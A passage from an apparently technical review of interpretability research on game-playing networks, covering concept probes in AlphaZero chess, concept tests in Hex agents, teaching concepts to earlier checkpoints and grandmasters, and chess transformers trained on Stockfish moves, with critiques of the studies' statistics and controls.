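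In the last pairing, the version from step 128,000 was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. The journal article reports that it had 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.

His assessment supports the sequence in the value predictions, with material first and king safety later. But experts often begin with lost pieces when they describe weak play, so some agreement was likely anyway. The games also used search, so the differences he saw could come from the priors, the values or both. A stricter test would give several strong players the same games without the step numbers, have each choose the main reason for every loss from a fixed list, and measure how often they agreed.

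### Do tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skills before positional ones. Tactical play seeks short-term gains such as winning a piece, while positional play depends on advantages that may take many moves to matter. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings, including the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian, and ten quieter ones, including the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, or 1,000 per set, at about one second per move.

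| Checkpoints | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version's lead was larger in the tactical openings both times, by 22 and 29 Elo. McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and describe it as circumstantial evidence that tactical skill develops earlier or faster.

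With a draw counted as half a point, the later version scored 89.1% in the first set of tactical games and 87.7% in the positional ones. If all the games were independent, this 1.4-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could easily explain it. The difference in the second comparison is 3.6 points with a standard error of 1.4, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. However, each set had only ten openings. If the expected score varied between openings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of openings alone would add a standard error of about 2.2 points to each difference.

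Quiet openings also produce more draws, which can hide a difference in skill. Among games with a winner, the version from step 128,000 won 91% in the positional openings and 81% in the tactical ones. The version from step 64,000 won 98% and 95%, respectively. By this measure, the later version's advantage was larger in positional play.

Even if the Elo differences are real, tactical and positional skill improving at different speeds would explain them better than one developing before the other. If tactical skill came first and positional skill caught up later, Elo gains should eventually be larger in the positional openings. Testing this would require matches between later checkpoints.

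McGrath and colleagues suggest that the search could delay positional skill. An even prior spreads the simulations over many moves, so the search cannot look far ahead. With 800 simulations, a search that tried 20 moves equally at every ply would get only about two plies deep, while one that tried three would get about six. As the prior concentrates on fewer moves, the search can reach the long-term consequences that positional play depends on. Repeating the matches without search would help show whether limited depth causes the delay.

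### Does shared timing show a cause?

McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that concepts and openings are linked, and they consider material and mobility the most relevant concepts. The basic idea is plausible, since a network that hasn't learned what the pieces are worth cannot detect that an opening tends to lose them. That would fit the flat prior of the first 25,000 steps.

But many other abilities were improving at the same time. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in every game, and the version from step 64,000 scored 89% against the one from step 32,000. Almost any two skills measured over this period would seem to rise together. With 209 concepts to choose from, some would probably match the opening curves even if they had nothing to do with openings.

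AlphaZero's move choices could also affect how easily the probes read concepts in its layers. The probes use positions from human games, which early self-play games probably don't resemble much. Once AlphaZero adopts standard openings, it trains on more human-like positions, which alone could make concepts easier to read in the test positions. Researchers could check this by also running the probes on a fixed set of positions from early self-play. If the concepts became readable there at the same time, the change in openings would be an unlikely explanation.

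The concepts developed very similarly in the two training runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, seeds 1 and 3. If the seeds are numbered in the order of the published Ruy Lopez table, one of these networks preferred 3...a6 and the other preferred the Berlin. The measured concepts might explain why both networks concentrated on these two replies, but not why each preferred a different one.

### What a probe can miss or misread

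A probe can find information that the network does not use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained probes on two Go networks, one of them from ELF OpenGo, to predict which words human commentators used about a position. They tested 30 Go terms and 60 control words. For each word, the score is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

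The Go terms were generally much easier to predict than the control words. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 in the two networks, about the same as "joseki" (0.87 in both). A Go network does not need the English word "opponents" to choose a move. Tomlin and colleagues think the probe detects Go concepts that tend to occur when commentators use the word. Similarly, a probe for king safety could be detecting something that merely tends to accompany a safe king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out with their probes.

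Low scores are ambiguous too. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a queen in danger by activating the unit for the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are most often in danger, so the concept scores well below 1 even though the network represents it on every square.

A probe's score can also be imperfect because AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate positions differently. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for the capture because its search continues through exchanges, but AlphaZero's network does because its search may stop partway through one.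 These errors came from the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the team tried.

A complex probe might learn a concept by itself instead of reading it from the network, and McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to reduce that risk. But sparse linear probes can miss information that more complex ones can read. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), using a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuilds it from them. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at reading from those numbers whether White had a queen. The network still rebuilt positions almost perfectly, so the information had to be there, and a probe with two hidden layers tracked it more accurately.

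### Do readable concepts matter for play?

Pálsson and Björnsson also measured how much individual concepts contributed to playing strength. They trained versions of Stockfish's neural network, which evaluates positions but doesn't give move probabilities. For each version, they removed every position with a certain feature from the training data. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data.

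Removing positions in which only one side had a queen lowered playing strength by 31.6 Elo, the largest drop. Removing bishop-pair positions lowered it by 21.7 Elo. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, which the researchers expected to be irrelevant, lowered it by 1.8 Elo, too little to distinguish from zero.

The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. This suggests that concepts with higher probe accuracy tend to matter more, but with only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. Probe accuracy was almost as high for a bishop-pair advantage as for a knight-pair advantage, but the Elo loss for the knight pair was only 10.0, less than half that for the bishop pair.

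The drop in the probe's accuracy when the network trained without the concept was a better guide to the Elo loss. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlation between the two was 0.92 (interval about 0.4 to 0.99). Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, one of the controls in the AlphaZero study, did not improve the correlation much for any type of probe. These results come from a small evaluation network after training, and removing positions may also have removed other useful patterns. They are still a good reason not to rank concepts by readability alone.

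Researchers can also change a network's activations and see whether its output changes. McGrath and colleagues considered this but warned that it could push the network into states that never occur naturally, making its later calculations meaningless. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes changing activations by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that steering the chess engine Leela Chess Zero away from concepts associated with safe play changed its final move in many puzzles.

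In AlphaZero, this kind of experiment would not show whether learning about material caused the change in openings. Material is level at the start of a game, and the prior for 1.e4 comes from earlier searches that compared the positions that move leads to. Removing material from the activations in the starting position might therefore have no effect on the prior, even if learning about material made the network prefer 1.e4. A better test would be to restart training from the checkpoint at step 10,000 and, whenever the search evaluates a position in self-play, subtract the part of the value that material predicts. If material matters in the way McGrath and colleagues suggest, the prior should stay nearly even for longer than in an ordinary run from the same checkpoint.

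## Hex: when the search, the network and the play each show a concept

A probe can find a concept in a network that never uses it to choose a move. To compare the concepts a network represents with those it uses in play, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, ran probes and specially built test positions on the same checkpoints of AlphaZero agents that play the board game Hex.

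In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Stones never move or leave the board. The game can't end in a draw, because a player can completely block the opponent only by finishing their own chain.

The simplest concept in the study is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that do not touch but have two empty cells between them, each adjacent to both stones. Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* gives the example of White stones on c6 and e5. If Black plays d5 or d6, White connects the stones by playing the other cell. White can therefore treat the stones as connected without using a move to join them. Both cells must be empty, so there would be no bridge if Black already had a stone on d5 or d6.

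Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from Seymour's guide and a guide by King. Besides the bridge, the concepts include three larger patterns of safely connected stones, connections to an edge, two kinds of ladder, and two kinds of cell that are not worth filling.

### A board with one winning reply

To build a test board, Lovering and colleagues placed the pattern randomly on a 9×9 board, connected each player's stones to that player's edges, and added other stones to make the position valid. The example below follows the same steps but needs no extra stones. B and W are stones, dots are empty cells, and asterisks mark the two empty cells of Black's bridge, d5 and e5.

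```
    a b c d e f g h i
1   . . . . B . . . .
2    . . . . B . . . .
3     . . . . B . . . .
4      . . . . B . . . .
5       W W W * * W W W W
6        . . . B . . . . .
7         . . . B . . . . .
8          . . . B . . . . .
9           . . . B . . . . .
```

White moves first and intrudes at e5, leaving Black 65 legal replies. Black wins at once with d5, which joins the upper chain to the lower one. After any of the other 64 replies, White plays d5 and wins. If White had intruded at d5, Black's only winning reply would have been e5.

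A checkpoint's policy network passes this test if its top move is d5. With tree search, the checkpoint passes if the search distribution gives d5 the highest probability. A uniform prior would give d5 a probability of 1.5%, so checkpoints should rarely pass by chance. Lovering and colleagues used 100 boards per concept and repeated the tests with three random seeds.

The agents came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of how playing strength depends on computation and board size. The main agent has eight layers of 512 neurons and uses a 64-node search. As Black, it won 92.2% of its games against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

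The boards have to be set up so that the agent needs the pattern to win, because AlphaZero's loss rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position in the study's supplement, Black could end the game at once, but in most of 100 searches the agent gave more probability to a slower win. From another won position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 self-play continuations. When Lovering and colleagues left the opponent's stones unconnected to the edges, pass rates fell, because the agent could ignore the pattern and still win later. Changing which colour owned the pattern or whose turn it was made no significant difference.

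### Probes on the same checkpoints

For the probes, the team generated about 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some without, and kept about 500 for testing. As a control, they shuffled the cells of each board, using the same random rearrangement for all boards. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The difference in probe accuracy between real and rearranged boards is the concept's selectivity. With accuracies of 95% and 70%, for example, it would be 25 percentage points.

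This control suits Jones's networks because they are fully connected. Each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, so nothing in the design indicates which cells are neighbours. Before training, a rearranged board should therefore be about as easy to read as a real one, and selectivity should be near zero, so high selectivity later has to come from training. Lovering and colleagues report high selectivity in the trained network.

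They also separate short-term uses of a concept from long-term ones. A use is short-term if the concept is enough to win the game, like the bridge in the example. The same bridge in the middle of an open board is long-term, because Black would still have to reach both edges. Probes detect short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers.

Similarly, in the AlphaZero chess network, a possible checkmate in one move is easier to decode from later layers. But in Hex, a short-term pattern nearly decides the result, so a probe close to the output could be detecting an imminent win, which the network needs for its value estimate, rather than the shape of the bridge. Testing a probe trained on bridges on boards where Black is about to win without a bridge would help distinguish the two explanations.

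### The order in which the concepts appear

Lovering and colleagues found that agents started to pass more tests about halfway through training, and that the pass rate rose earlier with search than with the policy network alone. For most concepts, test results also improved before probe results did.

| Change in the main agent | Point in training |
|---|---|
| Test results start to improve, first with search and then without it | about 50% |
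| The first layer starts to reflect which cells are close together | about 50%, after the first improvements in the tests |
| Early signs of the concepts turn into usable skill, in the team's interpretation | about 60% |
| Each cell's nearest neighbours in the first layer almost match the real board | 75% |
| Test results and probe accuracy level off | near the end |

The percentages appear to be shares of the checkpoints, since the charts begin at 5%, or one checkpoint in 20. Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially by computation, so the middle checkpoint comes much earlier than halfway through training. If each checkpoint had used 1.5 times as much computation as the one before, the tenth of 20 would come after 1.7% of the total and the twelfth after 3.9%.

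The team plotted the lag between the search and the policy network but did not put a number on it. Jones's results on playing strength allow a rough estimate. In his agents, ten times more training computation could replace about 15 times more search, down to a search of a single node. By that rule, doing without a 64-node search takes about 34 times as much training:

10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34

This figure covers whole games and the best agents of any size, so the lag for a bridge could be much shorter. It still supports the general idea that a later network can do without search what an earlier one needed search to do.

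An average pass rate also does not show where on the board the network has learned a concept. A 9×9 board has room for 176 bridges, counting all three orientations. A fully connected network does not automatically apply what it learns about a bridge in one corner to a bridge in another. A pass rate of 50% might therefore mean that the network is unsure everywhere, or that it replies correctly in half the locations and fails in the rest. Grouping the test boards by the pattern's location would distinguish these cases.

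### Why the search passes first

On the bridge board, a search that tries d5 reaches the end of the game and gets the exact result, so it needs neither an accurate value estimate nor any representation of a bridge. Because the prior has to learn the move from many such searches, we would expect it to lag behind the search, given AlphaZero's design.

Jones adapted Grill and colleagues' formula for the search distribution, π(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)), and set c, the weight of the prior, to 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work. For 64 simulations and 65 legal moves, λ is about 0.004. Suppose the prior is the same for every move, d5 has a value of 1 because it wins, and the other moves have a value of 0. The search distribution then gives d5 about 99.6%, while its prior is still 1.5%.

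The search can also miss the win. Its budget of 64 nodes is too small to try all 65 replies, and a low c favours moves that already look good over moves with little support so far. This may be why even the agents with search did not improve on the tests until the middle checkpoints.

That late improvement complicates the claim by Lovering and colleagues that tree search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them. The search rules are the same at every checkpoint, so if a later checkpoint passes more tests with search, its network must have better priors, better values or both. The values could reflect a bridge long before the prior ranks the right reply first. Researchers could check by running each checkpoint's search once with an even prior and once with the same value for every unfinished position.

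The comparison with the probes is less direct because pass rates and probe accuracy have different ranges. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* defines the first improvement as a 5% rise over the baseline. If a pass rate climbs from 0 to 100% while a probe's accuracy climbs from 60% to 100%, and both have completed the same fraction of their climb at every checkpoint, the pass rate gains 5 percentage points after 5% of its climb, but the probe does so only after 12.5%. The test would appear to improve first even though neither was ahead. Measuring when each curve reaches half of its total rise would avoid this.

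The ladder concepts are exceptions to the order, because probes could detect them easily from early in training. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because ladders run along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements. The order therefore depends partly on how hard a pattern is for a probe to detect. There is much stronger evidence that search passes the tests before the policy network does, because both are tested on the same boards with the same definition of a pass.

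A third curve in the charts rises earliest. It counts the boards on which the search gives the correct move a score more than one standard deviation above the average move. The team interprets it as a sign of information that comes before a full concept. But this test is also easier to meet than ranking the correct move first. If the scores followed a bell curve, about ten of the 65 replies in the example would meet it.

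### Having a concept and using it

Forced boards have a correct answer, which famous openings usually lack. When one AlphaZero run moved towards the Berlin Defence and another towards 3...a6, the shift in the priors was not evidence that either had improved. On the bridge board, any increase in the prior for d5 is an improvement, because every other move loses. A researcher could therefore record that prior at each checkpoint, along with the pass or fail result.

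Running the probes on the same checkpoints also reveals mismatches between the test and probe results. An agent may pass the tests before a probe can detect the concept, which would suggest that it gets the move from search or from a simpler rule. It may also fail the tests after a probe can detect the concept.

Cells that are not worth filling come closest to the second case. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. A cell is captured if, when the opponent plays there, its owner can make it dead by replying correctly. To pass these tests, the agent had to avoid dead and captured cells throughout a self-play continuation. By the end of training, it still played in one in about 25% of the tests.

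That failure rate is hard to compare with the results for the bridge, where one correct reply is enough to pass. An agent that avoided useless cells 97% of the time would fail about 26% of tests in which it made ten moves. An agent can also waste a move and still win. In one of the won positions from the supplement, most of the available moves had values above 0.98, which gave the search almost no basis for preferring the useful ones.

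*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) cites the Hex study as evidence that AlphaZero can learn sophisticated concepts while its policy and value predictions remain inconsistent. The wasted moves are weak support for this, because an agent with no incentive to win quickly can recognise a dead cell and still play there. A board where wasting one move loses the game would better test whether the agent uses the concept.

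### Other reasons for the right move

A correct reply does not prove that the agent recognised a bridge. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* acknowledges that every test board can also be read as a position where the agent must interrupt the opponent's chain. In the example, White's intrusion leaves no intact bridge on the board, only a gap at d5 that both players need to fill.

A control board could have the gap without the bridge. For example, Black could have stones on e1 to e4 and e6 to e9, and White on a5 to d5 and f5 to i5. Black, to move, must play e5 or lose. If a network learned to pass boards like this at the same checkpoint as the bridge boards, the bridge tests would probably be measuring whether it can fill the last gap in a chain.

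The position before the intrusion gives another test. It is White's turn, but Black has already won with correct play because the bridge will hold. A network that treats the two stones as connected should give Black a value close to 1. A network that can only fill gaps is less likely to do so, since White could fill either cell first. Tracking this value across checkpoints would test whether the network treats the stones as connected before White intrudes, which Black's reply to the intrusion does not show.

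The constructed positions may also be unlike any in self-play, where two complete walls meeting at a bridge should be rare. An agent that has learned a concept could then fail its test because the board is unfamiliar. The nine concepts come from guides written for people, so the tests cannot detect a pattern that the agents use but human players have not named.

Most people play Hex on boards larger than 9×9. Jones stopped at that size because it was the largest on which MoHex could play perfectly. A 64-node search covers a smaller share of the moves on a bigger board, so it might take longer to find the winning reply, and its lead over the prior could shrink.

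Lovering and colleagues tested four agents with two to eight layers, each from a single training run. Their three seeds repeat only the tests, so the study does not show how much the order of events varies between training runs of the same design. Measuring that variation would take little computing time. Jones's fastest 9×9 agent came close to perfect play in about three hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 29 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten outcome would take about 87 hours.

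## Teaching an earlier AlphaZero network a concept and testing its moves

McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's openings changed at about the time that many chess concepts became readable in its layers, but the rest of its play was improving too. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues deliberately changed a network's move preferences. They trained an early AlphaZero checkpoint on positions that exemplify one concept, then measured whether it agreed with a much stronger AlphaZero network in other positions with the same concept. The work first appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

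### Finding a concept that has no name

The probes in the earlier AlphaZero study could only test for concepts that people had already defined. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that chess players might not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in one layer's activations, written as a list of weights v. A position's score for the concept is the weighted sum v · z of its activations z, as with a linear probe.

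The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, had different top moves. A lead of 75 Elo predicts a score of about 61% in a match, so the weaker version was already close to full strength. AlphaZero therefore probably learned any idea behind the stronger version's choice late in training.

From each position, tree search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior lines with lower values or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues look for the smallest weights that score the preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every step:

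minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

The activations at step t are zₜ⁺ in the preferred line and zₜ⁻ in the inferior one. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. The inequality also needs a minimum gap or a similar condition, since weights of zero would otherwise satisfy it.

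Each concept comes from comparing a preferred line with several inferior lines that branch off from it at different steps. A ten-step line compared with five inferior ones gives only 50 inequalities, while the main layer that the team searched has 16,384 activations, so many directions can satisfy them all. Some of these directions will fit only the position they came from.

The team searched layer 19, the last in the network's main stack, and layer 23, in the policy network. They chose these layers by comparing the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs differed very little (728 and 730), so the gap isn't explained by AlphaZero's games having more varied positions. But an extra direction in the activations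 isn't necessarily a chess idea, so these figures are more useful for choosing which layers to search than as evidence of new knowledge.

### Choosing the positions and the student

Schut and colleagues then look for more positions, called prototypes, that fit the concept. They run a new search from each candidate position and check whether the preferred line scores at least as high on v as an inferior line at every step.

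In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue with Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 and moves its pieces to the queenside, the other half of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, this slow plan is the only way to keep White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

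They then split each concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The teacher is the strong AlphaZero network. The student has to be able to play chess but not have learned the concept, so they use an earlier checkpoint from AlphaZero's training. They measure how well the student has learned the concept by how often its top move matches the teacher's on the test prototypes.

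The student is the latest checkpoint whose top-move agreement with the teacher is below 0.2. This measure ignores how strongly a network prefers its top move over the alternatives, so the student may prefer its own moves to the teacher's only slightly, and a small update could then make their top moves match.

The selection rule can also pick a checkpoint whose agreement was low partly by chance. Suppose agreement on a concept's positions fluctuates between 18% and 24% over several checkpoints. The rule picks a checkpoint near 18%, and almost any further training could bring the agreement back up. A control student that starts from the same checkpoint is therefore essential.

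The student in the published training curves comes from training step 16,000. At that stage in the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero's prior was still spread almost evenly across the possible first moves, and its evaluation of material was crude. If this student was similar, it still had a lot of ordinary chess to learn as well as the concept.

### The training and its control

Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the KL divergence between the two networks' move probabilities:

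loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(· | x) ‖ π_student(· | x)), where x runs over the training prototypes

The training targets come from the teacher's policy network, so the student learns without search or self-play. If the teacher gives Qc1 a probability of 70% and the student gives it 2%, that move adds about 3.6 bits to the KL divergence. The student also learns the probabilities the teacher gives to the other moves.

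As a control, the researchers trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's move probabilities as targets. They didn't use human games because AlphaZero's games are stronger and more like the ones the network normally trains on. They tested both students on the concept's held-out positions and on random positions.

| Student's training positions | Agreement on the concept's held-out positions | Agreement on random positions |
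|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the concept | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Random | Much smaller gain | Much smaller gain |

After 50 passes (epochs) through the training positions, the concept-trained student agreed with the teacher as often as a network trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps, depending on the concept. The test positions were not in the training set, so the student could not have memorised their answers. However, the comparison with self-play favours the method, because the student receives the right moves from a finished network, while AlphaZero had to discover them through search and learn the rest of chess at the same time.

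The teachability stage, which includes the choice of student, removed 97.6% of candidate concepts. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both. To test novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used.

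Such heavy filtering makes it more likely that some concepts pass by chance. If 10,000 useless candidates each had a 1% chance of passing, about 100 would pass. If researchers select concepts and report results using the same test positions, the gains of the concepts that pass will also tend to look too large. Measuring the gains again on new prototypes would correct for this.

Even on random positions, the student trained on a concept's positions improved more than the student trained on random positions, so part of its advantage is not specific to the concept. The prototypes may be more instructive than an average position. Suppose the concept-trained student ends with 60% agreement on the concept's positions and 40% on random ones, while the control student ends with 30% and 25%. The concept-trained student is ahead by 30 points on the concept's positions and by 15 on random ones, so general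 improvement does not explain the other 15 points of its lead on the concept's positions.

### Why this is better evidence than a training curve

The two students start with identical parameters and learn from the same teacher, so the difference between them comes from the positions they trained on. An ordinary training run doesn't allow this comparison, because many abilities improve together and there is no second network that lacks only one of them.

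The experiment also tests the concept direction v. Schut and colleagues used v to choose the training positions, and the student also improved on other positions chosen with v, so the moves in these positions must have something in common that a network can learn. The researchers report that a random vector would bring no such improvement.

But the researchers changed the student's training data, not the teacher's activations, so v, like a probe, may still pick out information that the teacher does not use to choose its moves.

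### A narrower pattern that fits the examples

The student may also have learned something simpler than the concept. If most prototypes of the queenside plan require a queen retreat, a student could gain many matches by raising the probability of every queen retreat. Held-out positions would not reveal this shortcut, because a random split gives the test set the same bias as the training set. If some prototypes come from the same game, the two sets could also contain nearly identical positions, so splitting the prototypes by game would be safer.

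Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how easily a narrow pattern can fit a few examples. They gave language models four positions that followed a strong move and four that followed a weaker one, and asked for a rule that separated the two groups. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produced a rule that checked for White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. The rule fitted all eight examples but had little to do with why the strong move was better.

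To catch rules based on incidental details, Press and Golubev used what they call nearby negatives. They followed a good line of play for a few moves, replaced a later move with a weaker one that lost the advantage, and kept the resulting position. These positions look much like the good ones, so such a rule still accepts them. Fable 5's rule accepted every nearby negative and scored zero. With direct prompting, the eight models they tested had average scores between 3.1% and 17.3%.

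A similar test would work for AlphaZero's students. In the Qc1 position, a researcher could move one black piece so that the queenside plan fails and the teacher prefers Rxh5. A student that had learned when the plan works should switch to Rxh5, while one that had only learned to retreat the queen would still play Qc1. If a student agreed with the teacher on many such pairs, that would be much better evidence that it had learned the concept than agreement on the original prototypes alone.

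### Did AlphaZero learn the concept this way?

The student's success does not show how the original network acquired the concept during training, because the student copied a finished policy on a small set of selected positions instead of learning from self-play. The original network may have learned the same moves one type of position at a time, rather than acquiring the whole concept in a single step.

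The saved checkpoints could help show whether AlphaZero learned the concept as a unit or as separate patterns. If it learned the concept as a unit, its agreement with the teacher should rise at about the same time across all of the concept's prototypes, including those with different pieces or pawn structures. Otherwise, the rises should be spread out over training. Researchers could also check when a direction that satisfies the concept's inequalities first appears in the network's layers. They would need to fit a new direction at each checkpoint, because v was fitted to the finished network and the same concept may have a different direction earlier in training.

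Outside researchers cannot run these checks on the same networks, because the team could not release AlphaZero's code or games. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for such concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The paper comes with code for finding and analysing them.

### Four grandmasters and the same kind of positions

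Schut and colleagues also tested whether prototypes could change human choices. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

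| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move Be3. AlphaZero plays Bg5, provokes the pawn move h6 and then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

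Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant at the 5% level, but by a much smaller margin.

The study also had no human equivalent of the student trained on random positions. The researchers acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions before attempting the same final puzzles would help separate these effects from learning the concepts.

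Asking players to recognise a concept would test their understanding more directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring how accurately a person can predict whether a machine's chess concept applies to a new position. A grandmaster who could do this would know when the plan is appropriate, which can't be established from a few matching moves.

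## Chess transformers and language models trained on fixed data

In the concept-teaching experiment, the student network learned from a fixed set of positions by training to match a finished network's move probabilities. Many chess models learn only from fixed data, usually records of human games or positions labelled with an engine's best move. Their own play does not add to the data, so feedback from self-play cannot explain a change in their preferences.

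When the prior for 1.d4 rises in a model trained on fixed data, an earlier update must have caused the change. That update may reflect examples of the starting position, examples of other positions whose predictions depend on the same parameters, or noise. Fixed data do not remove the noise. Atari agents still had high churn when a fixed policy generated their training data.

The data also determine where the preferences should end up. Training reduces the negative log likelihood of the moves in the data. For a position that occurs many times, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the moves. If players choose 1.e4 in 60% of games and 1.d4 in the rest, a perfect imitator's move distribution in the starting position has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If an engine always labels the position with 1.e4, the entropy should fall to zero. Low entropy late in training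 may therefore be due to the labels rather than to one move being much better than the others.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's moves

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the moves Stockfish would choose. The model has 270 million parameters and was trained on 525 million positions, mostly from Lichess games. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, and the highest-scoring move became the label. Training lasted 10 million steps of 256 positions each, or nearly five passes through the data.

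The network reads a single position as a string of characters and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. It plays the most probable move without search, even if that move is illegal.

Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. Because the data were fixed, the researchers could be certain that the network had not trained on such positions and could use them as unfamiliar tests.

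Adding up the probabilities of all moves that start on each square shows how the network learned to choose a piece. In a puzzle with Black to move, the probability was spread almost evenly across the squares at the start of training. Partway through, it was concentrated on Black's pieces, except for a pawn on f7 that could not move. By the end, most of it was on the knight whose move solves the puzzle.

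These maps come from one puzzle and show only the starting squares of moves, so a checkpoint that moves the right knight to the wrong square could still look correct. Each map is also scaled to its own highest value, so equally bright squares on two maps can have very different probabilities.

The researchers measured legality on 1,000 familiar puzzles and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. They recorded how often the top move was legal, and also the legal-move mass, the total probability that the network gives to legal moves:

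M(s) = Σ p(a | s), where a runs over the legal moves in position s

One of the main results here is legal-move mass, the total probability the network gives to legal moves, which is hidden when those probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The share of top moves that were legal rose first on familiar boards and then on unfamiliar ones. Legal-move mass rose later, again on familiar boards first. Both measures ended close to 100% on both kinds of board, and most of the rise came early in training.

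The top move can be legal long before most of the probability is on legal moves. If one legal move has 3% and every illegal move has less, the top move is legal even when the legal-move mass is only 10%. Conversely, if thirty legal moves have 3% each and one illegal move has the remaining 10%, the top move is illegal even though the legal-move mass is 90%.

Mészáros and colleagues interpret the later rise as the network starting to identify all the legal moves. Legal-move mass cannot establish that, because a network that gives 99% to one legal move has a mass of at least 99%, whatever probabilities it gives the others. The training labels also do not encourage the network to separate illegal moves from terrible ones, since neither ever appears as the best move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make the same point about models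 trained on high-quality games. A stricter test would be to check whether every legal move has a higher probability than every illegal one.

### Rules or copied patterns?

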